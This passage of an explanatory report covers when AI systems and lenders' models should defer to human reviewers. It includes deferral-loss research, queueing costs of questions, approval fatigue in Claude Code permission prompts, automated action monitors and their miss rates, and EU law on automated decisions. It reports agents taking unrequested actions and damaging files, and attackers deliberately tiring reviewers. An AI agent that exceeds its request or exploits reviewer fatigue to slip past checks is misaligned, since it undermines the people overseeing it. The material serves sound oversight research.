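The questions themselves were useful. Four of the models chose the right cause 70 to 81 percent of the time after asking, about as often as the scripted person named it. But this person used the same words as the robot's list of causes. When the answer was closer to ordinary speech, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers," Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy after asking fell from 79 to 54 percent. So r in the formula depends both on what the person knows and on whether the system understands the answer.

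Sometimes the robot could get the information it needed without asking a person. The researchers' best classifier using camera images identified the cause of a dropped object only 55 percent of the time, but one using the arm's force sensors was right 99 percent of the time. When the researchers let the models read a text summary of the force data for a penalty of 0.5, reading it became the best choice for four of the six models once the penalty for asking a question reached 6. A designer should therefore check whether the system can get the missing information elsewhere before it interrupts someone.

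The thresholds follow from the costs and would hold for any model with the same accuracy. The findings about behavior are less general because the six models were much smaller than leading models, and each was tested on only 35 or 36 cases per type of failure.

### Learning which cases to pass on

So far p and r have been averages for a type of decision, but both vary from case to case. A lender's model may make a high-confidence prediction for one applicant and a low-confidence prediction for another, and a loan officer may assess self-employed applicants well but recent immigrants poorly. A deferral rule can use these differences to select which cases a person should review.

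The simplest such rule is the reject option, which lets a model decline to make a prediction. Chow's rule, published in 1970, sets how confident the model must be to predict, based on the penalty for declining as a share of the penalty for a mistake. If that share is 20 percent, the model should predict only when its most likely answer has more than an 80 percent chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question, where the model answers yes if the chance of yes is above 80 percent, answers no if it is below 20 percent, and otherwise declines.

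For the lender with the poor appeals process, a check costs $40 and a mistake costs $2,736, a ratio of about 0.015. If loan officers never made mistakes, the lender should send them every refusal with more than a 1.5 percent chance of being wrong. If they are wrong 3 percent of the time on every kind of case, the cutoff rises to about 4.5 percent. With the better appeals process, it is about 5.4 percent.

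The weakness of Chow's rule is that it treats every declined case as equally costly, although the person who gets it may be much better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma and is unsure about a rare form without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing that form, the model should make the prediction despite its doubts. They call their alternative learning to defer. It trains the model to reduce the mistakes of the whole system, including those of the person. For each training case, the loss is:

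loss = (1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (person's loss + fee for asking)

Here s is 1 if the model passes the case to the person and 0 if it decides by itself. If the person's loss is the same in every case, this becomes the ordinary reject option.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using simulated decision-makers instead of real people. In one test, the decision-maker had information that the model lacked, but the researchers reversed 30 percent of its decisions about younger defendants or male patients to make it unreliable for those groups. The decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone, because the model sent it more cases from the groups for which it was reliable. Real reviewers may be harder to learn from, because their mistakes are unlikely to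 follow such a simple pattern.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if the only goal is to minimize mistakes and there is no penalty for asking, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Training a model to follow this rule is harder, because mistakes are counted in whole numbers and standard training methods need a loss that changes smoothly. Researchers therefore train with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

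Mozannar and Sontag's substitute treats "defer" as one more possible answer. If the task is to sort images into ten categories, the model spreads its probability, q, over eleven answers. For each training image, the loss is:

loss = −log q(correct category) − log q(defer), with the second term included only if the expert was right

The model can lower its loss by raising the probability of the correct category or, only when the expert was right, the probability of deferring. Suppose that for some kind of image the best category is right 70 percent of the time and the expert 90 percent. With enough training, the model gives that category a probability of 0.7 ÷ 1.9, or 0.37, and deferring 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 0.47, so it defers. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their loss is consistent, meaning that minimizing it leads to the best deferral rule if the model is flexible enough and has unlimited data.

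A simpler method trains one model to do the task and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then lets the expert decide when the second model is more confident than the first. The joint method did better than this when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images, it reached 70 percent accuracy, compared with 62 percent for the simpler method.

But accuracy alone can make a deferral rule look better than it is. In a test with simulated human labelers who were right 95.2 percent of the time, the joint method reached 96.3 percent accuracy and the simpler one 95.1 percent, while the joint method sent the labelers 48 percent of the images and the simpler one only 21 percent. That is about 23 extra questions for each mistake avoided, which is worthwhile only if one mistake is worse than 23 questions. Mozannar and Sontag note that a designer can add a penalty for each question to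 the loss, and anyone who pays for reviewers' time should do so.

More recent work lets systems choose among several reviewers. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) allows each expert to be a person or another model and gives each its own cost. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the penalty for choosing an expert is that expert's prediction loss plus a known fee. The paper proves that as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, the decisions approach the best possible ones. A lender could use this kind of loss to choose between a junior loan officer and a more expensive specialist.

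Consistency guarantees less than it may seem to, because the models people use can represent only some rules. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) discusses a second guarantee, that training will find a rule that makes no mistakes if the model can represent one. Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks this guarantee. Other papers drop the assumption that the reviewer stays the same and is always available. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with experts who have a backlog of cases and whose accuracy the system has to learn from delayed feedback. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts who change over time.

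All of these methods need past cases for which the designer knows both the right answer and the person's answer. An image library can supply them, but a lender has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted. Its deferral rule can only be based on those cases unless it makes some trial loans to applicants it would normally reject.

### Badly calibrated scores

A deferral rule with a correct formula can still fail if the probabilities used in it are wrong. Suppose the lender with the poor appeals process has a model that estimates a 2 percent chance of a mistake for a group of refusals, when the true figure is 6 percent. The estimate is below the 4.5 percent cutoff, so the lender lets the refusals stand. Each refusal then costs $164 on average, compared with $122 if a loan officer had checked it.

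The scores don't have to be exact everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the cutoff a case falls. If the cutoff is 80 percent, it makes no difference whether the true chance is 88 or 96 percent. The lender should therefore concentrate its audits on refusals with scores near 4.5 percent. It will need to audit many of them, because 100 refusals would contain about three mistakes if the true rate were 3 percent and six if it were 6 percent, and chance could easily produce that difference.

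### Unfamiliar inputs

A model's confidence scores are least trustworthy for inputs unlike its training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to answer. In ambiguity rejection, the training data includes similar cases, but the model cannot reliably pick the right answer. In novelty rejection, the case is too different from the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken, conditions have changed or someone is trying to deceive the model. Confidence scores can help with ambiguity, but a model may give a very high score to an answer about a case unlike any in its training data.

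*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested whether confidence can signal when models that analyze satellite images should defer to a person. On clean images, the models were correct more often when their confidence was higher. On images altered by, for example, adding cloud or motion blur, confidence was no longer a reliable signal for deferral. Averaged over 15 models, 9.9 percent of the test images produced confident mistakes linked to the alterations, and a rule that refers only low-confidence cases to a person would have missed all of them.

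Training the model to defer does not solve the problem either. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested learned deferral rules on images with added blur and noise and found that they performed poorly. With one method, lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes made the model defer less often, so a designer who lowered it to get more human review could get less.

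A separate check can catch some of these cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental monitoring, found that a risk estimator could underestimate the risk for a river that was not in its training data. The paper's method measures how far each input lies from the training data. If the input is farther away than 95 percent of the training examples, the method treats the chance of a mistake as at least one half, even if the estimator gives a lower figure. If the reviewer is perfectly reliable, the system then asks whenever the burden of asking is less than half the harm of a mistake.

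The check will also flag the ordinary cases that lie beyond the limit, about one in twenty. It misses changes that don't show up in the inputs. For example, if a large employer in a town closes, applications from the town may look the same as last year's, even though the applicants are now less likely to repay.

### Unequal deferral between groups

A deferral rule can also treat groups of people differently, even when the reviewer is fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with a model that flagged tweets as hateful or offensive. They compared how often harmless tweets were wrongly flagged when written in African American English and when not. The difference was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for the simulated expert, but it rose to 0.449, about twice the model's own figure, when the two worked together under the simpler, confidence-based rule.

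A fair reviewer who makes no mistakes can still widen the gap in wrongly flagged posts between two groups. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30 of 100 harmless posts from one group and is confident each time, and wrongly flags 10 of 100 from another group but is unsure about those. The rule sends only the unsure cases to a reviewer, who corrects all of them. That leaves 30 wrongly flagged posts in the first group and none in the second, so the gap grows from 20 posts to 30.

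When Mozannar and Sontag instead used an expert who made more mistakes on the other tweets, the difference for the whole system fell to 0.151, below that of the model alone. A designer therefore cannot predict how fair the system will be by testing the model and the reviewer separately.

Learning to defer can partly compensate for a biased reviewer if the designer includes fairness in the loss. In simulations by Madras and colleagues, the model did this by learning to defer at different rates for different groups. In lending, this could mean that a person is less likely to review applications from a group that loan officers treat unfairly. Those applicants might get more accurate decisions, but some would object to losing the chance to explain themselves to someone. The lender should record how often the model defers and how often the final decision is wrong for each group, because a low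 overall error rate can hide large differences between groups in either.

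## What it costs to ask a person

So far the cost of asking, c, has been a single number, such as 50 cents for a question about a file or $40 for a loan officer's check. A designer who counts only the reviewer's time will usually set it too low. A question also interrupts whatever the reviewer was doing, delays the case, delays other cases, and leaves less attention for later questions. The designer can measure each part separately:

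| Part of the cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Minutes of work | The time between opening a question and answering it |
| Interruption | How much longer the reviewer's own work takes, and how much more tiring it is, in hours with questions than in hours without |
| Delay to the case | The time until the answer, multiplied by what an hour's delay costs |
| Delay to other cases | The extra waiting that one more question causes in the queue |
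| Lost attention | The fall in the share of mistakes the reviewer catches as questions add up |

### Minutes of work and interruptions

The time it takes to ask a person varies widely. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people took about eight seconds each to allow or refuse an AI assistant's actions. A doctor quoted in *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* estimated spending two to three minutes on each of 60 to 70 alerts a day. That adds up to 2 to 3.5 hours a day, and the doctor's schedule left no time for it.

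A question can interrupt a person's work for longer than it takes to answer. *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) logged the computer use of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. After switching to an email or instant message, people took eight to ten minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left. Those who had responded at once then needed another 11 minutes after an instant message, or 16 and a half after an email, to get back to where they had been. After 27 percent of alerts, people stayed away for more than two hours from the window they had just been using.

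These figures probably overstate the time lost to a yes-or-no question. People used the break to read other email and start other tasks, and some of that was useful work. In interviews, they said they often checked their email without any alert. The times also varied so much that a few long absences must have raised the averages.

A better-known figure comes from slides by Mark (2008) on how people return to interrupted work. They resumed 82 percent of it on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds away. This figure is also easy to misread, because people worked on about two other things in between, which took up much of that time.

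Interruptions can strain people without reducing their output. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that interrupted people finished tasks faster, with no difference in quality, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. A designer could measure the effect of interruptions by holding back non-urgent questions during randomly chosen hours, then comparing those hours with the others for reviewers' progress on their own work and how tired they feel.

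### What one more case does to the queue

Suppose a reviewer can decide 10 cases an hour. If 8 cases arrive per hour, each takes 30 minutes on average from arrival to decision. If 9.5 arrive, each takes two hours, even though the reviewer still keeps up. These numbers come from a standard formula in queueing theory:

average time per case = 1 ÷ (cases the reviewer can decide per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

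The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently, and that a single reviewer takes them in order. It also assumes that decision times follow an exponential distribution with an average of six minutes, so many decisions are short and a few are long. The time per case grows so quickly because the reviewer cannot save idle minutes for a later rush, and with little spare capacity, each backlog takes a long time to clear.

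The delay that one more case causes for all the others grows even faster:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time per case | Total delay that one more case causes for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 38 hours |

Suppose the reviewer costs $60 an hour and each hour of delay costs $1 per case. At 8 arrivals an hour, a question costs $8.50: $6 for the reviewer's work, 50 cents for its own delay and $2 for the delay to other cases. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, it costs $46, because its own delay rises to $2 and the delay to other cases to $38. A question that prevents $20 of harm is therefore worth asking at 8 arrivals an hour but not at 9.5. The designer is unlikely to notice the $38, because it is recorded only as slightly longer waits for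 other cases.

By the same arithmetic, sending a busy reviewer 8 cases an hour instead of 9.5, a reduction of 16 percent, cuts the average time per case by three quarters. A deferral rule should therefore refer fewer cases to a person when the queue is long.

Real queues will differ from the formula. Cases that arrive in bursts, such as loan applications after a rate cut, wait longer. Waits are shorter when decision times vary less. If every decision took exactly six minutes, the averages would be 18 minutes at 8 arrivals an hour and 63 minutes at 9.5.

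### Several agents sharing one person

In the queueing formula, a case can only wait until the reviewer gets to it. An AI agent with a question can also look for the answer itself or work on another part of the task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies how several agents should choose among these options when they all have the same person to ask.

In the running example, a manager has several agents, each handling one purchase. Each agent is missing a fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, that may or may not be in the records of earlier orders. In each period, an agent can either search the records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing fact. It can also send the manager a question, and withdraw it if a search then finds the fact. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each.

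The model has four charges: for each period a task remains unfinished, for each search, for notifying the manager of a question, and for the manager's time answering it. Notifying and answering have separate charges because a withdrawn question has already interrupted the manager but doesn't need an answer.

Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose the records have a 60 percent chance of containing the fact, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success, the second 21 percent if the first fails, and the third 14 percent if the first two fail. How many searches to try before asking depends on the charge for notifying the manager. In one example with these chances, an agent with no other work should ask at once if the charge is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8.

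One might expect an agent with other work to put off its question, since it can keep busy in the meantime. Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can be true. Suppose a period's delay, a notification and an answer each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. The manager is available half the time, the fact is in the records half the time, and one search is enough to find out. The expected costs are then:

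| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| The agent has one unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search before asking the manager, because it would otherwise sit idle while waiting for an answer. If it has other work, it should ask first, because the manager may answer while it works, whereas a search would take time away from that work. When the agent asks first, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent. A well-designed agent may therefore ask more often, so counting questions is a poor way to judge one.

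The agent with other work saves only 0.05 by asking first, and this leaves out the delay its question causes for other agents. A natural way to handle that delay would be to give each question a priority score, based on how urgent its task is and how likely a search is to succeed, and have the manager answer the question with the highest score. Wang and colleagues prove that no score of this kind is always right if it depends only on the agent's own task. Their example has three tasks:

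| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records contain the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The manager is always available, and one search finds any fact in the records. If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first, at an expected total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first. If C is waiting too, the manager should answer B first, at a cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65. While the manager answers B, A's agent will probably find its own answer, which leaves the manager free for C. A score computed separately for each task would be wrong in one of these situations, because A and B are the same in both and it would rank them the same way.

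The best plan has to account for all the tasks together, and calculating it exactly quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the lowest cost of each task if it had the manager to itself, and of each pair of tasks if they shared the manager. The pair's cost minus the costs of its two tasks alone is the extra cost of sharing. For example, suppose two agents can only wait for an answer, their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and the manager is available half the time. The less urgent agent will wait two extra periods on average, so the extra cost is 2. The method adds these extra costs to the costs of the single tasks to estimate the total future cost, and uses that estimate to choose what to do in each period.

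In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method's cost averaged 0.07 percent above the lowest possible. It was 18 percent lower than the cost of never searching and asking the most urgent question first, 29 percent lower than searching once and then asking, and 31 percent lower than asking in random order. Most of the saving came from choosing well between searching and asking, since a version that did this for each agent separately and ignored the sharing was only about 1 percent worse. Sharing matters more as the number of agents grows. With 48 tasks, the full method's cost was 12 percent lower than that version's.

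Wang and colleagues also had language models carry out purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the manager. When searching was expensive, the full method saved 11 percent on average compared with the version that ignored sharing if the manager was rarely available, but nothing if the manager was always available. A designer with one agent and an attentive user therefore has little to gain from this method. The model also assumes that every answer is correct, however many questions the person has already answered.

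### Approval fatigue

People tend to answer less carefully as questions add up. Hospitals have long seen this with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and found that clinicians dismissed about 80 percent of the alerts, with rates between 55 and 96 percent in individual studies.

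Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so a high dismissal rate does not prove that clinicians are careless. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of dismissals that were inappropriate ranged from 3 percent to over 90 percent. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues looked at 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. They recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

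It is also unclear whether fatigue comes from too many alerts at once or from seeing the same alert for months. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But their acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

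These results suggest that removing repeated and irrelevant alerts would help more than changing how old alerts look. The evidence is not conclusive because Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who may have differed in other ways. They also cite a study in which the response rate to an alert about clinical trials fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

For AI agents, the largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor in 2026. The testers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which asked for permission before acting. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They changed only the text, so approving the prompt did no harm.

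The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time. An automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 89.6 percent, barely more than the check alone.

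Testers refused a dangerous command about 17 percent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Fatigue within the session can't explain why about 83 percent approved the command even near the start. Some may not have understood it, and others may have learned to approve such prompts before the study.

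The setting probably also mattered. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if the command deleted something. A programmer with an unfinished project on the same computer would have more reason to read the prompt. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6 percent figure may therefore not apply to other users, but the gap between the testers and the automated check is too large to dismiss.

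Yan's experiment had a less discouraging result. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved or refused each action blocked 60 percent of these. Unlike Anthropic's dangerous commands, the actions included buying $12 of travel insurance and calling the airport to confirm a flight. It was probably easier to stay alert because there were only 18 prompts, they described each action in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal.

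How careful people are in general seems to be a poor guide to how closely they check the actions an agent asks them to approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That share was higher among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70 percent) than among those who knew of none (43 percent).

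People who are asked too many questions can also turn the questions off. According to Anthropic, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned off approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files.

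### Putting a price on lost attention

A designer can use results like these to estimate the last part of c. Suppose a reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous command falls steadily from 17 to 5 percent over 50 prompts, or by 0.24 percentage points per prompt. Suppose also one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, approving it does $1,000 of damage, and 50 more prompts will follow. One needless prompt then adds about 12 cents of expected damage. At $60 an hour, the eight seconds spent answering it cost about 13 cents, so lost attention nearly doubles the cost of the question.

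A system that asks less often can therefore be safer, even if it misses some dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks a person five times with one that asks hundreds of times. In the second system, the person is already approving everything when the dangerous request arrives. Suppose the first system recognizes only half of the dangerous commands and its reviewer refuses 17 percent of those, which stops 8.5 percent of all dangerous commands. The second system asks about every command, but by then its reviewer refuses only 5 percent of the dangerous ones.

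*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to tire reviewers on purpose, or to give them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Lowering the cost of a question

The simplest remedy is to ask fewer and larger questions. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans, which describe what the agent intends to do before it starts. This doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully, since most commands are harmless and even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and rejecting a plan may just be a way to ask for changes. But a plan is easier to judge, because users know what they wanted done and may not know what a particular command does. For example, an agent cleaning up a folder could show the owner one list of the files it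 wants to delete, sorted by type and age, instead of asking about each file. The system then has to ensure that the agent deletes only the files on the list.

Batching keeps the questions separate but delivers them together. A clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. The drawback is that the earliest questions wait for the last one. Suppose one question arrives each hour, every interruption costs $5, and every hour of waiting costs 50 cents per question:

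| Questions per batch | Interruption, per question | Waiting, per question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
| 5 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 10 | $0.50 | $2.25 | $2.75 |

Batches of four or five are cheapest in this example. If waiting were more expensive, they should be smaller.

Defaults can remove a question altogether. A thermostat could ask during installation how cold the house may get when it is empty, then apply that limit without asking again. Designers should be careful about inferring defaults from what people approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so it is weak evidence that a user wants the system to decide alone next time.

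Letting people write the rules may not help much either. Some of Yan's participants set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting something and reading private data. They could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask, and they chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules. The number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but writing the rules took time, so they did not reliably save time overall. These participants also blocked fewer of the unrequested actions, about 40 percent, mostly because they approved them when the assistant asked.

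Better timing makes a question less disruptive, though it still interrupts the person. Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues (2003) describe a system that estimated how much more useful a message would be now than later, and weighed that against how much it would disturb the person. They also describe "bounded deferral," in which a device waits for a good moment to interrupt but delivers the message by a deadline. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people often hurried to finish the paragraph they were writing before switching to an email or message, which suggests that the end of a paragraph might be a good moment. An agent could wait for a similar break, as long as the delay doesn't use up the reversal window. It should also keep working after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

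The largest reduction may come from an automated first check that decides which actions a person needs to see. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* studies a simple version in hospitals that uses records of patients tolerating a drug to identify false allergy alerts. In Yan's experiment, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to people, including all 7 that went beyond the request. People who saw only those 10 blocked 54 percent of the unrequested actions, close to the 60 percent for people who saw all 18.

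Anthropic's check for Claude Code has two stages. A fast filter blocks anything that looks suspicious, and a slower model reconsiders what the filter blocked. The second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 percent on 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. Together, the two stages missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic therefore advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

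With a check like this, a reviewer sees fewer actions, and a larger share of them are dangerous. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. A reviewer who saw all 10,000 would find one dangerous action per thousand. With the check, the reviewer would see about 48 actions, 8 of them dangerous, or one in six. Claude Code reduces the questions further by telling the agent to find a safer way when the check blocks an action. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

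### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A designer can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. Because the designer knows where the planted mistakes are, they can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes of that kind, which they can't learn from an approval rate.

The planted errors should resemble real ones, and an audit of past decisions can provide examples. A lender could invent an applicant whose income the software has misread as $4,800 instead of $48,000, then see whether the loan officer notices. For an AI agent, the designer can copy Anthropic's method and change only the text of a request. In either case, a wrong answer must not affect anyone's loan or files. The test should also include correct decisions that look suspicious, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

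Planted errors need to be rare. If a third of the cases in a test are wrong, reviewers will probably look harder than they do in ordinary work, where one case in twenty may be wrong. The designer should also place the errors at random points in each session. Otherwise, a fall in the catch rate might only reflect differences between people who work long sessions and those who work short ones.

The number of planted errors limits what the designer can learn. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 46 and 72 percent. For a good chance of detecting a fall from 60 percent in the first hour to 40 percent in the last, the designer needs about 95 planted errors in each of those hours. Ten reviewers would reach that number in about ten weeks if each saw one planted error in the first hour and one in the last hour every week.

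The results give r, the error rate after review. The lender assumed that review would cut wrong refusals from 5 to 3 percent, which means that loan officers catch 40 percent of them if they introduce no new mistakes. If a test shows that they catch only 20 percent, wrong refusals fall to 4 percent. With the poor appeals process, the check then prevents about $27 of harm per refusal and still costs $40. The lender could stop making the check, but it should first test whether officers catch more when they have fewer cases to review.

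## Decisions for which the law requires a person

The law may require a lender to keep a $40 review by loan officers even if a test shows that they catch too few mistakes to justify the cost. Some laws require a person to take part before an automated decision takes effect. Others let the system decide alone but give the person affected a right to have someone reconsider the decision. The laws also cover different decisions, so a lender that operates in several places may need several procedures for the same kind of refusal.

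### The EU's rule on solely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law and has applied since May 25, 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's explanatory text is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

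Article 22 generally requires human involvement before such a decision is made, with three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if a law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still provide human intervention on request and let the person give their point of view and contest the decision.

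A company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, according to 2018 guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU privacy regulators. Routinely applying the software's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

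The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from the bureau. SCHUFA told the applicant their score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It argued that it had made no decision, because it only supplied scores to the companies that did.

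The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how the bureau had calculated the score. A designer therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by buying the decisive prediction from another company.

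The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. In February 2025, in a case about the Austrian branch of the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet, it added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

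In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the wording, which would allow a company to make solely automated decisions "only where" one of the same three exceptions applied. The Court already treats the current wording as a prohibition with exceptions, so this part of the proposal would probably change little.

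The change to the contract exception matters more. Regulators have interpreted "necessary" strictly, so a company cannot use the exception if a less intrusive method would work as well. The Commission's wording would make it irrelevant whether a person could have made the decision. A lender with enough loan officers to read every application could still argue that it needed automated refusals to offer contracts. The Commission did not propose to change the separate paragraph that contains the right to human intervention.

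The Council, where the EU's member governments negotiate, has changed its position on this. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22. But the May 21 compromise again included a rewrite of the article, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026). That version kept the phrase "right not to be subject" and moved the point about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that can influence how courts read a law but does not bind them. It also tasked the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, with specifying criteria for decisions under Article 22.

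Neither version is law. EU governments agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. A joint draft by two of the Parliament's committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee (MLex, 2026, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*). Until the governments and the Parliament agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

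### High-risk AI and platform work

The EU AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, remaining aware of automation bias, and being able to override or stop it. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals are high-risk, except those used to detect fraud.

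These articles do not require a person to decide every case. A lender could comply with the AI Act by having trained staff monitor the model and step in when needed, and still break the GDPR by letting the model refuse applicants when no valid exception applies. Oversight can also meet the legal requirements without working in practice. The duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Barczentewicz gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for listed uses, which include credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

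The Platform Work Directive has a stricter rule for people who find work through an app, such as drivers and couriers. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Software can flag a courier for suspected fraud, but a member of staff has to decide whether to suspend the account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If it finds that the decision violated the worker's rights, it has to correct the decision or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

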